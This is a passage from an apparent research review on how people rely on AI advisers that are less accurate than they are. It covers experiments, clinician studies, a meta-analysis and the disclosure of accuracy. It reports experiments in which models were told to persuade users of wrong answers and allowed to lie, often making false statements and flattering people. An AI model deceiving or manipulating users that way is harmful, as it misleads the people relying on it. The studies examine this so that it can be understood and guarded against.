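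Experiment 2 alone doesn't show that people were reckless to follow the adviser. Their average confidence in their first answer to the final question was 23%, and by design about half of those answers were wrong. They had little to lose by following an adviser who might know something.

### Giving up a confident right answer

In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 people to get feedback or not, so differences between groups recruited at different times could no longer explain the results. For the final question, they chose the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Confidence on these questions averaged 95%, which puts the chance baseline at about 3%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every participant it persuaded was overrelying on it in the narrow sense.

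Among people who got feedback, 67% gave up their right answer for an adviser with a perfect record and 21% for an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave it up for the accurate adviser and 48% for the inaccurate one. This 10-point difference in favor of the inaccurate adviser is not statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points in favor of the accurate adviser to 30 points in favor of the inaccurate one. Without feedback, a good record could still have made people slightly more likely to give up their answer, but by nothing close to the 46 points seen with feedback.

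Feedback also had a drawback, because people who had watched the adviser get four out of four right were the most likely to abandon a correct answer.

These participants lacked the main cue that the optimistic view relies on. They had felt confident about their first answers to all four earlier questions, and the adviser, however accurate it was, agreed with two of those answers and disagreed with the other two. A perfect adviser agreed with the right answers and disagreed with the wrong ones, while a useless adviser did the reverse, but someone who didn't know which answers were right would see no difference between them.

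Jones and colleagues say that this balance may have prevented the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung observed. The experiments are therefore a poor test of whether users who are right well over half the time can detect a weak adviser by how often it agrees with them. They do test whether users can detect one from the conversation, since the arguments were almost the only evidence participants had.

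### Bare hints and human advisers

Half of the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and instead saw one message from "the LLM Assistant" that named the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons. On the final question, people followed these hints 17% of the time, compared with 42% for advice given in conversation, so wrong advice was much more persuasive when the assistant argued for it. Without feedback, people followed hints from the good and bad sources at similar rates (19% and 16%). With feedback, they followed hints from the good source more often, and the effect of a good record was not reliably different from its effect in conversation.

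Jones and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people learn from feedback how reliable a source is, whether it talks to them or not. A talkative AI has the added advantage of being persuasive, even when it hasn't earned anyone's trust.

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice got feedback. The researchers recruited adults online and told them only that they were talking to "an advisor", though 94% of those paired with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for humans.

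GPT-5 succeeded on the final question 90% of the time with a perfect record and 55% with a mixed one, but the difference in record had no significant effect for human advisers. Human advisers often didn't understand the answer they had to defend (one told a participant that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity"), and their explanations may have cancelled the benefit of a perfect record.

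Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers is "lost rather than gained". They had expected people to begin warily and come to trust an adviser as it proved itself, but they found little sign of this. In the group whose adviser had a perfect record, GPT-5's success rate when it disagreed rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which was not a significant change. In Experiment 2, success rates started high and did not change systematically.

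That may be slightly too strong. Most of GPT-5's first-conversation advice was true, which raised the starting figure. In a fairer comparison, not planned in advance, success rose from 74% to 90%, so a perfect record may add something. But if trust starts high and only visible errors reduce it, a user who never sees the errors will keep trusting a weak adviser about as much as they did at first.

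### Signs that people do notice something

People could sometimes detect bad arguments. In the Experiment 3 conversations without feedback, when the adviser contradicted participants on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 48% when arguing for the false one. Bare hints showed no such difference (25% and 32%), so people seem to have noticed the problem from the discussion rather than from the answer itself.

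Jones and colleagues then pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record could not have affected the comparison. The adviser persuaded participants of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time. The gap grew with the participant's prior confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. Confident participants resisted more when they were right, but when they were wrong they gave way almost as readily as anyone else.

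The example from the start shows how far this sensitivity would go towards protecting a user. With the 65% adviser, the 80% user's break-even ratio was about 2.15. Applying the acceptance rates from Jones and colleagues to this user gives:

| Source of the acceptance rates | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Ratio | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Experiment 3, earlier questions, no feedback | 81% | 48% | 1.7 | 77% |
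| AI, pooled estimate at 90% confidence | 77% | 60% | 1.3 | 73% |
| AI, pooled estimate at 50% confidence | 83% | 82% | 1.0 | 68% |
| Another person, Experiment 4, final question | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 79% |

Tossing a coin at every disagreement would give 72.5% accuracy. At 90% confidence, the participants could recognise some bad arguments but would barely do better than the coin, because they accepted so much good and bad advice alike, and at 50% confidence they would do worse. With a human adviser, they would have lost almost no accuracy. These final accuracies are only a rough guide, because the rates come from harder questions than the user's would be.

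Even when people rejected false claims, they didn't become less willing to follow the adviser. Participants without feedback rejected more of the bad adviser's arguments on the early questions, then followed it just as often on the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Some of Lu and Yin's participants likewise kept relying on a model after confidently disagreeing with it.

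People's ratings of the advisers reflected the advisers' accuracy more than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had said something incorrect. The average was 3.0 for the adviser that had always been right and 4.0 for each of the other two. So participants had noticed some inaccuracy, but not enough to separate an adviser that was wrong half the time from one that was wrong every time. In Experiment 3, people without feedback rated the bad adviser as more deceptive and less persuasive, but their estimates of how often it was wrong did not track its actual error rate.

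Even with feedback, people could rate an adviser poorly and still follow it. After the last conversation in Experiment 1, participants rated the consistently wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for whether they would follow it in a real situation, but 61% of them had just followed it on the final question. A manager who surveyed staff about an AI tool could therefore hear well-founded complaints from people who were still accepting most of its suggestions.

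People who described themselves as more expert in a field gave more accurate first answers in it, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Advisers were more persuasive when they flattered people, and this association remained when the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message. The researchers did not randomise flattery, though, so it may not have caused the difference.

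### How far the results carry over

The researchers in these experiments instructed the models to win people over to the assigned answer, permitted them to lie and told them to build rapport. When the assigned answer was false, the models made false statements in 94% of conversations. An ordinary weak adviser, by contrast, makes its mistakes by accident. It may hedge, contradict itself or back down when the user objects, any of which would give the user a clue that it might be wrong. GPT-4.5 sometimes backed down despite its instructions, and when a model gave up its position in a disagreement, it won the user over only 8% of the time.

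People can also mislead others when given similar instructions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz takers who talked to a person arguing for wrong answers scored 62.4%, 7.8 points lower than people who took the quiz alone. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered scores more than human persuaders did when it argued for wrong answers, and raised them more when it argued for right ones.

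The bare hints in Experiment 3 are closer to a tool that only displays a suggestion. People followed far fewer of them, which supports the optimists' point that discounting advice limits the harm. But without feedback, discounting didn't help people tell the good source from the bad one.

Many of the questions also had counterintuitive answers, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew they were wrong this often would be right to doubt a confident answer when an adviser argued against it. Users whose confidence is a better guide to their accuracy, such as people working on familiar cases in their own job, have more reason to keep their answers, and might do so.

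There were also only five conversations, all in one sitting, and in Experiment 1 each lasted little more than a minute. Participants earned nothing for being right and could not look anything up. All the participants who received no feedback were undergraduates at one American university. Months with the same tool would give users more chances to catch an error, so the experiments are better evidence of how people treat a new adviser than of how much they eventually trust it.

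### Genuine mistakes and rising confidence

Advice can mislead people without any attempt to persuade them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could answer or decline to answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Some could consult the model Step 3.5 Flash or see answers it had given earlier. The model got such questions wrong almost every time, although nobody had told it to.

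When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. People with the AI also rarely said "I don't know"; in one experiment, they declined to answer 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for people without it. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the AI must have replaced some right answers people would have given without it, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

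The third experiment also measured confidence. Without the AI, average confidence was 30% and average accuracy was 28%, so people as a group judged their own accuracy realistically. With the AI, confidence rose to 76% while accuracy fell to 10%. As in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the AI affected people's confidence in their own answers, which they would need to judge the AI.

Small payments raised accuracy a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, accuracy with the AI was between 14% and 17%. In the fourth experiment, people with the AI lost about 6 cents a question on average and people without it lost about half a cent, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice. When the advice appeared automatically, 7% of unpaid participants' answers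 were right, compared with 27% among people who saw no advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, so they could measure how often people accept wrong advice but not whether they accept right advice more often. Following the AI may also have been reasonable. The researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, which all failed one question but often answered the others correctly. People who are used to such models have some reason to expect a good answer to a film question, and nothing on the screen showed that this model was worse.

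*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, some with the option of using a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when they had no chatbot, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to any mixture of right and wrong advice, a chatbot that was right on more than 37.5% of these problems would have raised their overall accuracy.

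Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even when its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and gave them feedback on each problem, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

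## Whether being better than the AI is enough to catch its errors

Optimists expect someone who is better at a task than the AI to notice many of its mistakes, so they think a weaker adviser would do little harm. Pessimists think that knowing the answer and knowing when to trust someone else's answer are separate abilities, and that people often have only the first.

### Gains where people outperform the AI

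The optimists' best evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, people received the AI's input and then made the final decision.

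Because the experiments measured performance in different units, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. For human–AI synergy, leaving out a small correction for sample size,

*g* = (mean with the AI − mean of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much performance varies between participants. If it is 10 percentage points of accuracy, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

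Across all the experiments, *g* was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination did somewhat worse than the better partner alone. But *g* was −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) where the AI was better than people, and +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) where people were better than the AI. Where people were better, the baseline is their own performance, so advice from a less accurate AI improved their results on average.

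These participants couldn't have gained accuracy by choosing at random, because a user who settles disagreements by coin toss loses accuracy when the adviser is weaker. At least some of them must have had some idea of whose answer to trust.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an algorithm overall are also better at deciding when to rely on it. Their example is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), which used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

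### What the average leaves open

The difference between the two kinds of experiment could arise even if better users are no better at deciding when to defer. The 80% user from the earlier example gained 2.2 points with the 65% adviser by accepting 60% of its correct suggestions and 20% of its wrong ones. If the same user accepted suggestions at the same rates from an AI that is right on 95% of cases, they would reach 90.6%, which is 4.4 points below the AI. *g* would then be positive in the first experiment and negative in the second, even though the user's judgement hadn't changed.

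The comparison is also between tasks more than between people. Someone looking at a photograph may see that the AI has named the wrong bird, while a fake review gives the reader little to check. If people tend to beat the AI at tasks where its errors are easy to see, the result doesn't show that a more accurate person would do better than a less accurate one at the same task.

The bird example is weaker support than it looks, because some participants were told which kinds of case the AI handled worst. Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate. One group saw only its suggestions, while another also saw how often it was right about the kinds of case it handled worst. Only this second group identified birds significantly more accurately than people without the AI, and the 90% in the example appears to be its score. People without the AI could tell two similar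 species of woodpecker apart, but those who saw only its suggestions did so significantly less often. The AI was right about these woodpeckers one time in five.

A third task from the same experiment gives more support to the idea that being better than the AI is enough to catch its errors. People alone classified satellite images with about 90% accuracy. The AI was 73% accurate, so following it in half of their disagreements would have lowered their accuracy by about 8 points. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without the AI. With about 25 people in each group, they could have missed a small loss, but these users seem to have avoided much of the possible damage, even though they were told the AI was far more accurate than it was.

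Other experiments in the meta-analysis gave participants more help than that. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that 98 of the 370 results came from studies in which some participants learned the correct answers. The average of +0.46 therefore doesn't measure only what people can do without seeing outcomes or accuracy figures.

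It also compares group means. A group that beats the AI on average can include people who are less accurate than the AI, and they can gain just by deferring to it. Suppose that participants' accuracies follow a bell curve and that the AI is exactly as accurate as the average participant. If everyone below the AI's level always follows it and everyone above ignores it, the group's mean rises by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is close to the pooled estimate. Yet nobody who was better than the AI has gained anything. This can't be the whole explanation where people are well ahead: if the average participant is 0.8 standard deviations above the AI, the same behaviour raises the mean by only 0.12. (Participants would also need to know whether they were better or worse than the AI, which is what the two views disagree about.)

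A positive average effect is also compatible with some users doing worse. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.46 is an average gain of 4.6 points, which could mean that 70% of users gained 9 points and 30% lost nearly 6. An experiment that gives the AI to one group and compares it with another can't show which individuals lost. Results also varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in synergy to something other than sampling error, and their explanations account for only some of it.

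Publication bias may also have inflated the estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in the synergy results as a whole, but they did find signs of it in comparisons between people with the AI and people alone. When people outperform the AI, synergy is measured by that same comparison.

The meta-analysis still supports the optimistic view, because it shows that groups of people can gain from an AI that is less accurate than they are on average. A strict version of the pessimistic view would not predict this. Several medical experiments have compared people of different skill on the same task, which helps show whether skill itself protects people from the AI's errors.

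### Doctors who received wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. All of the first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of this table combines the results in the proportions of those 40 cases:

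| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right over the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

More experienced mammogram readers were less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, but even the best group gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, inexperienced readers typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

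These figures do not show how much the advice reduced anyone's accuracy, because the experiment did not measure how the radiologists performed without it, a limitation Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, and the radiologists may have made some of the errors anyway. Whether the advice did harm overall depends on how accurate they would have been alone. A very experienced radiologist who would have been right on 80% of the cases alone lost about 9 points with the advice, while one who would have been right on 65% gained about 6. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the 40 cases, so it is unclear whether it was less accurate than any of the three groups would have been alone.

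Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a larger experiment with the same gap. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis, and two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses.

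Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis on both wrongly advised cases and another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call those who got both wrong "susceptible". But if every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each wrong suggestion, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to the actual results. Two cases per person are too few to sort people into types. The group averages are more informative. From these figures, radiologists were right on about half of the wrongly advised cases and the other doctors on about 38%.

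Radiologists also lowered their quality ratings for wrong advice by more than twice as much as the other doctors did. They evidently noticed that something was wrong more often than one would infer from their diagnoses. Similarly, participants in the study by Jones and colleagues rated a chatbot poorly but followed its advice anyway.

### Experiments with an unaided baseline

A few experiments have tested the same clinicians with and without AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. Some of the AI findings marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63% of these falsely marked cases as unremarkable. With the AI, the inexperienced readers' share fell to 23%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at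 63%. The moderately experienced readers' share fell from 60% to 47%.

This result comes from only 30 readings per group in each condition, but it bears directly on the dispute. The least and most experienced readers did equally well on these cases when they worked alone, and both did better than the AI, which was wrong every time. Only the inexperienced readers frequently accepted the AI's wrong answers. So experience seems to have given the more experienced readers something besides the ability to read the scan correctly, perhaps confidence in their own reading.

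Experience isn't always enough to catch an AI's errors, particularly when the AI fails to flag something. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Like the aneurysm result, this covers only cases the AI got wrong, where its advice could hardly have helped, and the researchers deliberately included many such cases. The AI may have improved the same readers' accuracy on other cases.

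Trials of language models have so far tested a different situation, in which the AI is more accurate than the person it advises. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult case descriptions, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little from the model, but they may have prompted it badly or failed to recognise its better answers.

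A second trial randomly gave 44 doctors either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though every doctor had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without it.

One recent experiment used an AI that was about as accurate as the professionals it advised. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) trained a model that did well on its laboratory test but badly on X-rays from a hospital, where it was right on 12 of 21 examinations (57%). Without the AI, the 40 qualified radiographers in the study were right 57% of the time and the 54 students 50% of the time. Each participant judged three examinations without learning the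 correct answers. They first gave an opinion on the images, then saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the model's diagnosis, and finally saw the diagnosis itself.

After seeing everything, the qualified radiographers were right 65% of the time, better than they or the AI had been alone. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 65.2% when the AI was right and fell only from 68.6% to 64.3% when it was wrong. Students gained 13 percentage points when it was right and lost almost 10 when it was wrong. Both groups' trust in the AI dropped by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, even though nobody had told them it was a poor model. This seems to fit what optimists predict, but the study had no accurate AI for comparison, so trust might have fallen just as much with a good one.

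### How often clinicians followed right and wrong advice

Whether clinicians could use a weaker adviser without becoming less accurate depends on how often they follow its right suggestions, and how often its wrong ones, when these contradict their first answers. Neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Gaube and colleagues collected first answers, so these rates can't be calculated from their experiments.

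*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports enough to calculate both. The data come from a randomised trial in which 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet that can become cancerous) with and without an AI. In the 1,034 paired decisions the paper breaks down, the doctors were right 69% of the time without the AI and 74% with it, and the AI was right 85% of the time.

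The table applies the doctors' rates to the 80% user with the 65% adviser, who needs a ratio of about 2.15 to break even. For the radiographers, it uses the net change in each group's accuracy, because individual switches could have gone in both directions:

| Clinicians | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Ratio | Accuracy of the 80% user at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
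| Expert endoscopists | 28% (16 of 57) | 28% (5 of 18) | 1.0 | 76% |
| Other endoscopists | 38% (70 of 183) | 29% (15 of 52) | 1.3 | 77% |
| Qualified radiographers | 30% (net) | 6% (net) | 4.7 | 82% |
| Student radiographers | 23% (net) | 16% (net) | 1.4 | 78% |

The endoscopists barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Their overall ratio is 1.25 (rough 95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.9), which is below the break-even point. They still gained from the advice because their AI was much more accurate than they were. The experts were no better than the others at telling right advice from wrong, though they made so few decisions that their true ratio could be above 2.

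Only the qualified radiographers exceed the break-even ratio in the table, and their result is fragile. The drop from 68.6% to 64.3% is based on 39 final decisions, so it represents fewer than two answers. Two more lost answers would lower the ratio to about 2.2. Participants also gave their first opinions on individual images but their final ones on the whole examination, and seeing all the images may have helped them regardless of the AI.

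None of these rates comes from people who were clearly better than their adviser, so the data can't rule out the optimists' view. If the optimists are right, the endoscopists would have been more discerning with a worse AI, and applying their rates to the 80% user is too pessimistic.

Experts can also avoid wrong advice by resisting advice in general. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians descriptions of children and, for half of the cases, a program's suggestion about autism. When the program was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right on 4 of 6 decisions, and trainees were right on none of 4. But when the program was right, the trained clinicians were right on only 9 of 16, so they may have been ignoring it more than judging it, though these numbers are tiny. Ignoring advice, like discounting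 it, is a good defence against a weaker adviser, but it wastes the advice of a better one.

### An experiment that would separate the views

The research lacks an experiment that compares each user individually with the AI. Researchers would first measure each participant's unaided accuracy on a task they know well. About 250 cases per person would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant an AI that is 15 points less accurate than that person, equally accurate, or 15 points more accurate. Participants would record an answer before seeing each suggestion, and would never learn the correct answers or the AI's accuracy.

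Jaquiery's dots experiment was close to this design, but its advisers were simulated, and its participants had learned in practice trials how accurate they were. A better test would use the real mistakes of a classifier or language model, which may overlap with the user's own and come with persuasive reasons.

Optimists would expect people to follow the AI less often when it is less accurate than they are, and to accept enough right suggestions for each wrong one that their own accuracy stays the same or improves. Pessimists would expect people to accept suggestions at about the same rate whichever AI they used. Testing people of different skill with the same AI would show whether skill helps them judge suggestions or only makes them more reluctant to change their minds.

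The researchers should also mix some unaided cases among the assisted ones, because a person who did well on the first test may have been lucky, and people tire or improve as they go. They should report each participant's results as well as the mean. Over 200 assisted cases, someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement with the 65% adviser would lose 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, give or take about 6, which is just enough to show that this person would have done better alone.

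## The view that users should be told how accurate the AI is

Users who can't judge an adviser from its answers might do better if someone told them how often it is right. Supporters of disclosure think that a weaker adviser does harm mainly because people overestimate it, and that knowing its actual accuracy would correct this. Disclosure also takes little effort from users, who only have to read a number. But that number may not apply to the cases in front of a user, and users may not know their own accuracy well enough to compare it with the adviser's.

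### An experiment with hidden and disclosed accuracy

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for disclosure. The study used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, such as a mountaineer or a former senator. Only the real one has to answer questions truthfully.

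Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts, guessed who the real person was in each, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own guess or submit the AI's. They earned $3 if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

The AI's guesses came from a system built on GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The researchers put together sets of five transcripts on which the system had been right once, twice or three times, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. About half of the participants learned the AI's score on their five transcripts before making their final choices, while the others learned only that an AI had read the same transcripts.

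| AI's accuracy | Shown to participants? | First guesses right | Guesses switched to the AI's | Final guesses right | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

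(The switching figures are shares of all guesses, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed, so they are lower than reliance as defined earlier.)

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched at about the same rate whichever adviser they had, as the pessimistic view would predict. With the 20% adviser, switching significantly lowered their accuracy. Telling people the AI's accuracy cut switching by more than a third for that adviser and by almost a third for the 40% adviser. It made no significant difference for the 60% adviser, which helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy.

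Disclosure's benefit to accuracy is less certain than its effect on switching. With the 20% adviser, people finished with almost the same accuracy whether or not they knew how accurate it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer a benefit because the uninformed group lost 4.6 points and the informed group lost almost nothing. But the uninformed group happened to start nearly 5 points higher, so it had more right answers to lose. The changes in accuracy suggest that disclosure prevented a loss of about 4 points, but the final scores suggest no benefit.

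### Expecting too much of the AI

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the harm with a simple model. Let *a* be the user's accuracy, *b* the AI's accuracy, and *e* the accuracy the user expects the AI to have. A user who doesn't know *b* follows the AI if *e* is greater than *a*, and ends up with an accuracy of *b*. A user who knows *b* follows the AI only if *b* is greater than *a*.

Not knowing the AI's accuracy therefore does harm when

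*b* < *a* < *e*.

Suppose a user's accuracy is *a*, the AI's is *b*, and the user estimates the AI's accuracy as *e*. The user follows the AI if *e* is above *a* and otherwise ignores it. When *b* < *a* < *e*, the user follows a less accurate AI and loses *a* − *b* in accuracy. Telling the user the AI's true accuracy prevents the whole loss. It also helps when *e* < *a* < *b*, because the user would otherwise ignore a more accurate AI. If *b* and *e* are both above *a*, or both below it, the true figure doesn't change what the user does. In this model, a true figure never makes anyone less accurate.

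Participants' expectations fit the model. In all three groups, those who never saw the AI's score estimated its accuracy at 54% to 58% on average. That was about right for the 60% adviser, but far too high for the 20% one. The researchers asked for these estimates at the end of the experiment, when people might have been justifying what they had just done. So they also collected estimates from about 180 other people before showing them any of the AI's guesses, and paid for correct ones. These people expected an accuracy of about 63%.

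People who expected the AI to be more accurate switched more often. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to switch on a given transcript for each additional right answer out of five that they expected from the AI, after the researchers adjusted for people's confidence and how difficult they found the transcript.

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute undue reliance on the poor advisers entirely to inflated expectations, but this correlation doesn't support so strong a claim. The disclosure is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. It reduced switching only when the disclosed figure was lower than people had expected.

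### Scores from other cases

Participants in the informed groups knew the AI's exact score on the cases they were judging. Real users can't know that score in advance, because calculating it requires the correct answers. A published score usually comes from other cases.

All three advisers in the same experiment were really one system, which had scored 56% on the full collection of transcripts. A company selling the system would presumably have published that figure. But people with the 20% adviser already expected it to be right about 54% of the time, so the 56% figure, though accurate, would have confirmed their mistake.

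The researchers chose those five transcripts because the system had mostly failed on them. With a system that is right 56% of the time, about one user in eight would get five results that bad or worse by chance. Over hundreds of cases, chance would almost never produce such a large gap, but the gap could arise if the user's cases were harder for the AI than its test cases, as hospital X-rays were for the model that Rainey and colleagues trained. A much smaller drop can make an AI less accurate than its user. If a user is right 80% of the time and the AI's published accuracy is 85%, this happens once the AI loses more than 5 points on the user's cases.

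In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach told people how accurate a model had been on test data, then let them see how accurate it was in practice. Both figures affected how often people followed the model, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the accuracy they observed. Users can therefore learn from experience that a stated score is misleading, but only if they find out which answers were right.

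A stated accuracy figure can lead users to disregard other evidence. Once Lu and Yin's participants knew the model's accuracy, they largely stopped judging it by how often it agreed with them. This is an improvement if the figure is true of the user's cases, because agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. But if the figure is too high, the user may ignore disagreements with the model, which are the only warning they have.

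### Knowing the AI's accuracy but not one's own

A user needs to know both *a* and *b* to decide whom to follow. The 65% adviser from the earlier example is right in only 32% of its disagreements with the 80% user, who should therefore usually ignore it. It would be right in 55% of its disagreements with a user who is right 60% of the time, so that user should usually follow it. Users can't work out from the adviser's published accuracy which of these two cases applies to them.

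The model assumes that users know their own accuracy, but the participants did not. Their average confidence in their first guesses was about 62%, but only about 35% of those guesses were right. Someone who believes they are right 62% of the time will think an AI with a disclosed accuracy of 60% is slightly worse than they are. People told about the 60% adviser switched on only 23% of transcripts and finished with 46% accuracy. They would have reached 60% by submitting all of its guesses, so they fell 14 points short even though the disclosure was accurate.

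The 20% adviser was unusually easy to judge once people knew its accuracy. They could see it was bad without knowing their own accuracy, because picking one of the three contestants at random works better. Even so, participants who were told its accuracy switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts. A weak adviser in ordinary work would probably do better than chance, so it would be harder for people to tell whether it was less accurate than they were.

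With a weak adviser, the dangerous mistake is underestimating oneself, and disclosing the AI's accuracy does nothing to correct that.

### Confidence attached to each answer

Users can use an overall accuracy score to decide whether to follow the AI in general, but not which of its answers to follow. A user who ignores an AI because its score shows it is less accurate than they are gains nothing from the answers that only the AI gets right. A confidence level for each answer could help the user find those answers.

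Suppose the adviser, which is right 65% of the time, reports 95% confidence on a third of cases and 50% on the rest, and is right at those rates. A user who is right 80% of the time, and follows the adviser only when it reports 95%, will be right on 95% of that third and 80% of the remainder. That is 85% overall, 5 points higher than the user would score alone, even though the adviser is much less accurate than the user.

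The confidence levels have to be accurate, though. If the answers marked 95% are right 75% of the time and the others 60%, the AI's overall accuracy is still 65%, but the same user's accuracy falls to about 78%. If the AI reports 95% confidence on every answer, the user follows it every time and their accuracy falls to 65%. Users also have to compare the AI's confidence with their own chance of being right on each case, and participants in the game-show experiment judged that chance badly.

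*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people made better use of advice when they saw the AI's confidence, its uncertainty, or an estimate of how likely it was to be correct. It also cites research suggesting that the benefits depend on users' expertise and on how they assess their own competence.

### Advisers that sometimes decline to answer

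An AI can also signal low confidence by declining to answer, which researchers call "abstention". Users then don't have to interpret a percentage. As in the earlier example of the specialist, a model that declines the questions it would get wrong can improve the accuracy of someone who is right more often than the model.

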